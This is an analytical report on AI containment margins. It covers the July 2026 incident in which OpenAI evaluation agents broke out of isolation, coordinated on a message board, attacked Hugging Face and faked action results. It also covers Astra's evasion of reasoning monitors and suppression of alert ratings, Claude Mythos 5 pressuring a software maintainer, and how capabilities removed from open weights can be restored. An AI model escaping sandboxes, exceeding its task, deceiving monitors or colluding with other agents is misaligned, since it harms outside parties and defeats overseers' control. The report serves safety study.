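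Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes while reasoning. When OpenAI asked the models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. Astra can also do more without written reasoning. AISI estimated that it could solve competition maths problems with a difficulty rating of about 31 minutes this way, compared with under four minutes for Sol, though some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. The trend extends beyond OpenAI. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

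Hacking is easier to catch than sandbagging because the actions themselves are evidence. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the decoys and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote less of its reasoning down and sometimes escaped that monitor, but a monitor with access to its actions as well caught every successful attack. More subtle sabotage was harder to detect. In one test, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented this as a permitted experiment, and a specialised monitor with full access did not flag it. In similar tests, Astra sometimes kept OpenAI's production monitor from rating an incident high enough to alert the security team. An incident recorded at low priority counts as undetected in the containment margin until someone who can act on it reads the record.

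A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo found that Astra voiced this suspicion in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, it did so in 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, which were closer to real work, partly address this concern. Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested only 9.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so suspicion that the models wrote down does not explain the improvement. OpenAI could not exclude tasks in which Astra suspected a test without writing it down, and Astra's growing ability to work without written reasoning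 makes this limitation more important.

### AISI's test with the safeguards off

AISI's Zero Energy test, published on 1 December, gives stronger evidence for the Critical rating than OpenAI had in September. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike Zero Energy, AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these earlier networks, which simulated a small, weakly defended company.

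| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Because there were so few runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence. AISI said the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier networks. It judged that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the network to hold for much longer.

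The jump from failing every attempt to succeeding every time may exaggerate the difference between the models. A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability, because one uncorrected mistake can end it. Suppose an intrusion has 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. A developer who sees steady progress on short tasks could therefore be surprised when models suddenly master long ones.

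Because AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off, the results show what an attacker could gain by defeating them. They do not show how difficult that would be. For a deployed model, the number of successful attacks is a product:

successful attacks = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × success rate once past them

Zero Energy estimates the last term for one kind of target, and OpenAI's jailbreak tests roughly estimate the middle one. Sol failed to refuse 41% of the jailbreak prompts but never broke into Zero Energy, so the product is zero. Astra failed to refuse only 8.5% but broke in every time, so 8.5% of attempts would succeed. The two figures come from very different tests and leave out the classifiers and account bans, so this is not a forecast. But it does show that better refusals may not make up for a new capability. On an easier network that both models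 can always break into, the same improvement in refusals would cut successful attacks by almost 80%. Replacing Sol with Astra could therefore make weakly defended companies safer and well-defended ones less safe.

A jailbroken model may also do worse than AISI's results suggest, because some jailbreaks make a model less competent. OpenAI's testers measure this loss when they rate a jailbreak. Someone who stole the weights would not face this loss, so a test without safeguards comes close to directly measuring what the model could do for them.

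### When the model improves and the permissions do not

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and rated it Critical too. The rating shows that both models have crossed the threshold, but not by how much. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time and about two-fifths of the money that GPT-6 Astra needed for the same intrusion. Even if OpenAI's safeguards were as strong as before, once an attacker got past them, a defender of a network like Zero Energy would typically have 27 fewer hours to notice the intrusion.

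The permissions in a programme such as Daybreak Blue can likewise come to cover more dangerous work when members move to a more capable model. Astra can attack harder targets than Sol, but the share of exploit-writing tasks each completed with those permissions barely reflects the difference, at 92% for Astra and 90% for Sol. OpenAI allowed for this at launch by starting with a small group of testers instead of giving the new model to every Daybreak Blue member. A safety case could make such caution a rule by tying each approval to a tested level of capability and requiring a new review when a model exceeds it.

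Permissions can also widen while the model stays the same. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser. OpenAI tested whether a dot would keep to the limits of each job during a long series of related tasks. It flagged moderate violations in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten, but no severe violations. Astra's original tests mostly covered single tasks, so they could not have measured this effect.

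## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion: time to escape and time to detection

The intrusion that led OpenAI to design Astra's decoy test left enough timestamps to measure a containment margin. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a very persistent research model that it never meant to release. Agents based on both models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability, as it explained when it first disclosed its role (OpenAI, 2026).

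### From the first signs to containment

The agents exploited flaws in a shared internal service to get past their isolation, which let them exchange messages and reach the internet. The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's August technical report, except the end time of the Hugging Face intrusion, which comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

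| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | A team noticed at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | Received an alert; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, repaired and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | – | Resumed cyber evaluations |
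| 8 July, 00:06 | Regained internet access | – |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Broke into a system run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | – |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face | – |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Took their last action there, after Hugging Face cut them off | – |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Were attacking OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | – | Began stopping the runs |
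| 20 July | – | Blocked the evaluation completely and linked it to Hugging Face |

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack. Most had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board.

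The agents could already produce the expected answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the intrusion could not have raised their scores. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while a few refused.

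### The containment margin

The intervals depend on where the clock starts and on which event counts as breakout.

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, to internet access | Evaluations resume, 7 July | Internet access, 8 July | About a day at most |
| Breakout, to the Modal customer's system | Internet access, 8 July | Break-in, 9 July | 32 hours |
| Breakout, to Hugging Face | Internet access, 8 July | First Hugging Face secrets, 11 July | 3.2 days |
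| Detection | Internet access, 8 July | Alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| Response, to the first stopped runs | Alert, 19 July | 17:37 the same day | 5.6 hours |
| Response, to a complete block | Alert, 19 July | Some time on 20 July | 12 to 36 hours |

If breakout means the first breach of Hugging Face, the containment margin is 3.2 days minus 11.7 days, or about −8.5 days. If it means the earlier break-in at the Modal customer, the margin is about −10.4 days. If it means internet access, which gave the agents the chance to attack outside systems, the margin is about −11.7 days. If containment means the complete block, each margin is up to 1.3 days lower.

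The margin is the time when the capability became usable minus the time when someone blocked it again. If the breakout and detection intervals share a starting point, moving that point a day earlier adds a day to each and leaves the margin unchanged. A dispute about when an attempt began therefore matters much less than a dispute about what counts as usable.

The detection time could easily have been longer. The alert on 19 July came from attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its data. Hugging Face's investigators had found an OpenAI server name in their evidence, so they might eventually have traced the attack themselves.

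Hugging Face also stopped the intrusion, six days before OpenAI's alert. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system that connected separate warning signs. But noze notes that several of Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the attack and that nobody gave them high enough priority. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The company cut the agents off about 2.4 days after they first breached its systems. That was too slow, because once the agents could run commands on one of its servers, they gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

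Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because it involved real attack code (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. A filter meant to slow attackers can therefore also slow a defender's response, unless the defender has arranged access in advance.

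OpenAI's response took 5.6 hours, which was fast compared with its detection, but in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, and created a new administrator account. Shutting down the research model took much longer. OpenAI reported that all work with that model family had stopped by 23 July, then found another copy running and shut it down on 29 July. Like the inspectors in South Africa, who had to establish whether a foreign government's list was complete, OpenAI had difficulty accounting for all of its own models.

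### Missed signals and the authority to stop a run

The 11.5 days began with the agents' second escape. OpenAI staff had seen signs of the first escape much earlier, but the people who could act on them either did not hear about them or were not persuaded.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The May sightings count as detection if that team had the authority to halt training, but OpenAI has not said whether it did. If so, detection was almost immediate, and OpenAI took 40 days to respond by taking the service offline on 5 July.

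The response to the 27 June alert is harder to excuse. The alert came within about a day of the agents gaining administrator control, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. On-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI's technical report does not give their reasons, but signs of hacking may have looked normal to them because ExploitGym is a hacking test. Responders needed a rule for distinguishing an attack on the assigned target from one on the test environment, and the authority to stop the run when they could not tell.

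The agents continued for another week, until their own activity brought the service down. OpenAI then stopped the evaluations, and over two days it removed exposed credentials, blocked the known route and rebuilt the service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access within about a day. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, since OpenAI could have made the same narrow repair and restarted just as quickly.

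The decision to restart was at least as important as the decision not to stop. Responders had repaired the flaw they knew about, but the research model had been in training while the board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later found that infrastructure probing and serious unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the model. The people approving the restart needed to ask whether the old route was closed and what the agents had learned, but they could not ask the second question without knowing that the agents had been cooperating.

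OpenAI judged these decisions slightly differently in two documents it published on the same day. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary says they "should have". In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), Jackson and Ford count several missed chances and call the limits of the outside investigation "terrifying". Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess OpenAI's investigation process, so their report cannot settle who should have stopped the run.

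Part of the problem was that the behaviour spanned two specialisms, security and alignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the intrusion mainly as a security issue and only later as a case of models adopting misaligned strategies. A security team might see a network scan with no outside attacker behind it, while an alignment team might see an agent cheating on a test, and each could reasonably consider its half of the evidence minor.

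Pausing is now the default response to the most severe alerts from OpenAI's monitors. These alerts page staff at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under this rule, uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop. OpenAI also promises clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, and is working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody answers. Some harmless runs will lose hours of expensive computing, but that loss is small compared with a negative margin of more than a week.

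### Whether production safeguards would have prevented it

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught the agents. In its tests, the filters for ordinary customers flagged ExploitGym work as unsafe. A separate model, which customers can use to review an agent's riskier actions in advance, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI examined. In preliminary experiments, the model was more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside its task when it ran with the instructions and software that surround it in OpenAI's products.

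The filters could not have been part of this evaluation, because a filter that blocks ExploitGym makes it impossible to measure hacking ability with it. The reviewing model and the clearer instructions are more useful, since both could limit where an agent hacks without stopping it from hacking the assigned target. A hundredfold drop would help a great deal, but perhaps not enough by itself. It would cut the 700 attackers to roughly seven, who might never have formed a working group, but one agent could have been enough to find a way out and post it for the others.

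OpenAI had not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the first Hugging Face breach. If responders had stopped the runs within 30 minutes of the page, the margin before that breach would have been at least 23 hours. The margin before internet access could still have been as low as −53 hours, because OpenAI's description also fits a page on the morning of 10 July.

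That estimate may come partly from testing the current system on examples it was adjusted to catch. When OpenAI reviewed the old runs, it used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, and the current system may include those improvements. The estimate also assumes that staff would have acted on the page, which they did not do on 27 June.

The independent investigators did not test any of this. Their remit covered neither the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards nor its planned repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. The closest independent evidence is AISI's later test of Astra, in which clearer limits on internet use almost eliminated out-of-scope behaviour. This supports the claim that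 instructions matter, but the test used a different model in a simulated setting.

Wijk and colleagues found signs that agents had faked the results of their own actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they studied, which complicates monitoring. All the cases they noticed were small tests, but their automated search missed several others because the faking was often complex, and they could not rule out more extensive faking. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded false results, but a monitor reading them would still be misled. The agents showed little sign of disguising their chain of thought, but Astra's greater control over its written reasoning suggests that later models could disguise theirs.

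### Tests that left real access open

In OpenAI's case the agents had to break out of their isolation, but Anthropic and AISI also reported incidents in 2026 in which the test settings had already given agents a route to real systems.

Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* adds that the methods were as basic as guessing weak passwords, and that OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic to look. Anthropic therefore found these cases in a later review, and the detection time includes the period when the tests went unexamined.

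AISI deliberately left internet access on in its July test, with the models' cyber safeguards off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

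In all these cases breakout time was zero from the moment the test began, so the containment margin was negative, equal in size to the detection time plus the response time. A faster response could make the margin less negative but never positive. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI once it knew, but by then its agents had already acted against real people. When a test setting leaves real access open, the margin can be positive only if someone finds the mistake before the agents start.

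These errors may be fairly common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents escaping from tests, inventing results or doing things their users did not want. The rate is unknown because nobody has published how many tests ran without incident, and developers may have missed other cases.

### What a claim that an agent is sandboxed needs to show

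OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. After the repair, three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but about 35 hours later one succeeded. Even if the attempts were independent, three failures would rule out only success rates above 63%, at 95% confidence. They rule out even less when agents learn from each failure and share what they find. A sandbox therefore needs testing by agents at least as capable as the ones it will hold, working together for as long as the real evaluation will last, and retesting after every repair.

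Testers can also measure whether an agent will use an opening when it finds one. In November 2026 Anthropic published results from a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a large improvement within a few months. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so it could behave worse in real work.

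A rate of 3.1% is also high for an evaluation with many agents. If each of 100 independent runs had a 3.1% chance of using outside access, the chance that at least one did so would be about 96%. The rate should be lower in most sandboxes, because they have fewer openings than one built to be weak. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and a shared message board makes the first success available to all of them.

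Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent must defeat four barriers and has a 10% chance against each. If the barriers are independent, it gets past all four once in 10,000 attempts. If testers switch two of them off and the other two depend on the same piece of software, the chance is 10%. OpenAI's evaluation was closer to the second case. Its product safeguards were off and its chain-of-thought monitors were not running. The barrier to the internet and the separation between agents both depended on one service. By 19 July the agents had also reached credentials for the monitoring tool. A safety case that lists several barriers should state which are on during the activity it covers, and which of them a single flaw could defeat together.

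OpenAI has responded mainly by adding barriers. It now uses more isolated sandboxes, two separate layers of network control, and required monitoring for its most capable models. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI is also working on training agents to stop when a task is impossible, which could help. No published test of either approach has yet been as demanding as the July evaluation.

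Most safety cases are written for a product at release, but a latent capability is usually least restricted before then. Evaluators switch off refusals and filters, give the agent hacking tools and long working times, and try to get its best performance. They often do this to the newest model, whose abilities they know least about. The research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion was never going to be released to customers, so a safety case limited to released products would not have covered it. A developer that wants to rely on isolation needs an approved safety case before the first dangerous-capability test begins. It also needs a named person who can stop the run and a different person who must agree before it restarts.

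## Open-weight models: how much training restores a suppressed capability

Isolation, monitoring and the authority to stop a run work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, and the only remaining barriers are in the weights themselves. The risk therefore depends on how the original training handled the dangerous capability.

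### Suppressed, unlearned and never learned

A capability is suppressed if the model has it but has learned not to use it. It is unlearned if the developer gave the finished model further training meant to remove it. It is never learned if the developer filtered the relevant material out of the training data, so the model had little chance to acquire it. These cases can look the same in ordinary use, because the model fails to give the dangerous answer in each, but the amount of training needed to bring the capability back can differ greatly.

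Breakout time is how long an attacker needs to get past a hosted model's filters or to retrain a downloaded model. Researchers can measure retraining in steps (single updates to the weights), tokens (the word fragments a model reads), computing time or money. A downloaded model's containment margin is negative however much retraining it needs, because the developer can no longer respond, but the amount still affects how soon the capability becomes usable and how many people can afford to restore it.

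Retraining doesn't count as a breakout if it ruins the model's general ability. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines why defences against malicious retraining erode, says that an attacker needs a model that both complies with harmful requests and retains that ability. A defence can work by preventing the retrained model from doing either one.

Two studies from 2024 showed that models can retain capabilities that their behaviour does not reveal. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore full performance without the password. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, and the models recovered most of their accuracy on other facts not covered in the retraining. The models could not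 have guessed those facts, so the information must still have been in the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make a copy of the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

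They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. Some later open models hardly need this step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined hacking tasks but complied after a few repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with offensive hacking without objecting.

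OpenAI's researchers then tried to add skill. For biology, they trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it expert data. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one internal test and lower on the rest. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. Its scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tests, so removing refusals exposed no additional capability. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

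Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 tries at each. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold in both areas even after this training. This is an inability argument, which is the right kind for an open release because it does not depend on safeguards that a downloader can remove.

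However, such an argument is only as strong as the attack it relies on. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their hacking data contained no real unknown flaws, that their tools were simple, and that they had not put back the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out. A year later, the Chinese company Z.ai got much more out of further training. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 about two months later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the initial run on general text. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was so good at exploiting flaws that Z.ai delayed publishing its weights by two weeks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public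 but not yet in users' browsers into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

Z.ai has more expertise and computing power than most attackers. But anyone could download GLM-5.2, and its weights were a good enough starting point for GLM-5.3. The developer of an open model should therefore repeat its worst-case test as training methods improve, although it cannot withdraw the model if the result changes.

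### Unlearning, and why copying into a blank model helps

Unlearning has so far been a weak barrier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that attackers can consistently undo the best methods within dozens of training steps.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the capability to remove. They trained a second model only on English to show what perfect removal would look like. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, which is about the best that training on outputs could achieve.

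When the researchers retrained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. The two imitators had behaved almost identically before the retraining, so the difference came from what remained in the weights. The researchers got the same result when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

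This suggests a way to make unlearning last. A developer can suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then train an untrained model to imitate the result. This second step, called distillation, copies the first model's behavior but not the capabilities left unused in its weights. Lee and colleagues found that distilled models resisted relearning much better than models that had only been through unlearning, and sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

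Distilling an unlearned model into a blank one takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried partly scrambling the unlearned model's weights with random noise and repairing the damage by distillation. Adding more noise made the removal more durable, but the repair took more compute. At the strongest setting, the model was as resistant to relearning the capability as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60–80% as much compute. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the training data, instead of checking all of it. Even so, removing one capability would take more than half the compute needed to train a new model, and most developers would probably prefer to filter the data for their next model.

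### Filtering the data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published test of training-data filtering. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the total. They tested the models on biology questions related to weapons work but harmless in themselves. Without answer options to choose from, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects.

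The researchers then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant science, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models whose safeguards were added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the comparison defences, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. A business adapting such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. The Wikipedia retraining did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

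Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped defend against this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together. An attacker who can find the right passages could also read them, so the model may add little. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage for hosted models, because a developer could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. The developer could later withdraw that access, and with it the capability.

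Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the main result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They retested the published models and found that a preparatory step, which took little compute and left the filtered model's answers unchanged, let it learn the test material almost as fast as the unfiltered model. A similar step made the unfiltered model look resistant. They also constructed a simple model that holds none of the information but recovers it in one step, proving that a lack of information cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery.

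Their retest was small, with three runs of 293 steps. The filtered model still scored lower on questions it had not trained on, 54% against 60%, but a gap that small could be chance. The filtered models lack the knowledge when released, but it is now unclear how well they resist retraining. A safety case should treat the 10,000 steps as a result for one method of attack.

Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. In the filtered subject, its largest models performed as if they had trained with over 7,000 times less computing power, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. These figures show how little the models had learned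 about the subject, but not how quickly someone could teach it to them.

Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons is specialised, whereas finding software flaws depends on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 mainly as a coding model and called its cyber capabilities "emergent". A filter that removed those capabilities might also remove much of the model's value as a product.

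### The results on one scale

The share of the original training that an attacker has to repeat gives a rough common scale.

| How the capability was blocked | Retraining | Share of original training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed (gpt-oss) | Assumed budget of $1 million or more | Up to about 10% per $1 million | Refusals near 0% |
| Unlearned (typical method) | About 50 steps | About 0.0003% | Capability returns |
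| Never learned (*Deep Ignorance*) | 10,000 steps | 0.055% | Model resisted, but a later study disputes why |

The first row is an upper bound, since removing refusals alone probably cost far less than the whole budget. It is based on a price of $3 per chip-hour, a rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and Epoch AI's estimate that training gpt-oss took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The second row applies the batch size and training length from *Deep Ignorance* to an attack of 50 steps.

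The last row looks much less secure when converted to money. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which costs roughly $100 at the same price, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker with $10,000 could do. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took out about 47 billion tokens. Training on all of them would cost about $16,000, or 8.5% of the cost of the original training, and would probably restore most of the missing knowledge. Much of that text was harmless, so a selective attacker could spend less. Breakout for this model probably costs between $100 and $16,000.

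Larger models would cost more to attack if the share stayed the same. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, repeating 0.055% of the training would cost about $570,000. But the share may change as models grow. It could rise, because the token-filtering study found that filtering works better on larger models. It could also fall, because larger models tend to learn new facts from fewer examples and have learned more neighbouring science from which the missing knowledge can be inferred. The results on Korean may also be too optimistic, because languages are easier to separate from each other than dangerous biology is from harmless biology.

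Experiments on small models are most useful for disproving general claims. If a small model can match a clean model's outputs and still quickly relearn the suppressed capability, then matching outputs do not prove that the capability has been removed from a large model either. If removal succeeds in a small model, that is only a reason to run the more expensive test on a large one.

Another approach is to make any retraining require more computing resources. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a model that needs almost the normal amount to run but disproportionately more to retrain. The knowledge stays in the model, so this would not stop someone with a working jailbreak. It could still be useful for weights that a developer never means to publish, since a thief would also need the extra resources to retrain them.

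### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can do everything that a downloader can do with an open model, and usually gets a more capable model. The thief may not have to retrain it, because developers keep unrestricted versions for testing. Wallace and colleagues, for example, compared gpt-oss with a "helpful-only" version of o3, and also had their own retrained gpt-oss, whose weights they did not release. A safety case that depends on secure weights therefore has to cover test versions as well as the product.

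RAND, a US research organisation, described 38 ways to steal weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and defined five security levels, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not promise to stop sophisticated state attackers. Both leading US companies still have security work to do. OpenAI strengthened protection for Astra's weights only in August 2026, after its first warning about the model, and Anthropic gave security as one reason for delaying its next training run until January.

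Attackers' tools have improved, so a developer that has tested its defences only against human intruders should test them again with agents like GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra succeeded in Zero Energy, but that doesn't show that it could steal weights from a company whose security staff are watching.

Containment margins may be positive in the case of theft, because weights are large files and take time to copy. Anthropic's 2025 measures included limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. As an invented example, suppose the weights fill one terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send them out in about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 2 gigabytes an hour, the same copy takes about 21 days. A developer that takes a week to notice the theft and another day to cut the connection has a margin of about 13 days with the limit and about −8 days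 without it. The limit doesn't protect against theft by routes it doesn't cover, such as an employee carrying out a storage drive.

The clock should stop when the copy is complete, even if the thief does nothing harmful with it for months.

### How soon open models catch up

Even perfectly secure weights restrict access to a capability only until someone publishes another model that has it. The breakout time for a capability, rather than for one product, is the time the fastest available route takes, whether that is a jailbreak, retraining, theft, or waiting for an open model. If an open model with the capability comes out in six months, a filter that would hold for two years protects the public for only six months.

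AISI's estimate that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, while on longer simulated attacks it was nearly seven months behind. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) likewise found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking, but six months behind overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

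Most estimates of the lag in general ability are shorter. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can handle. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) placed Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

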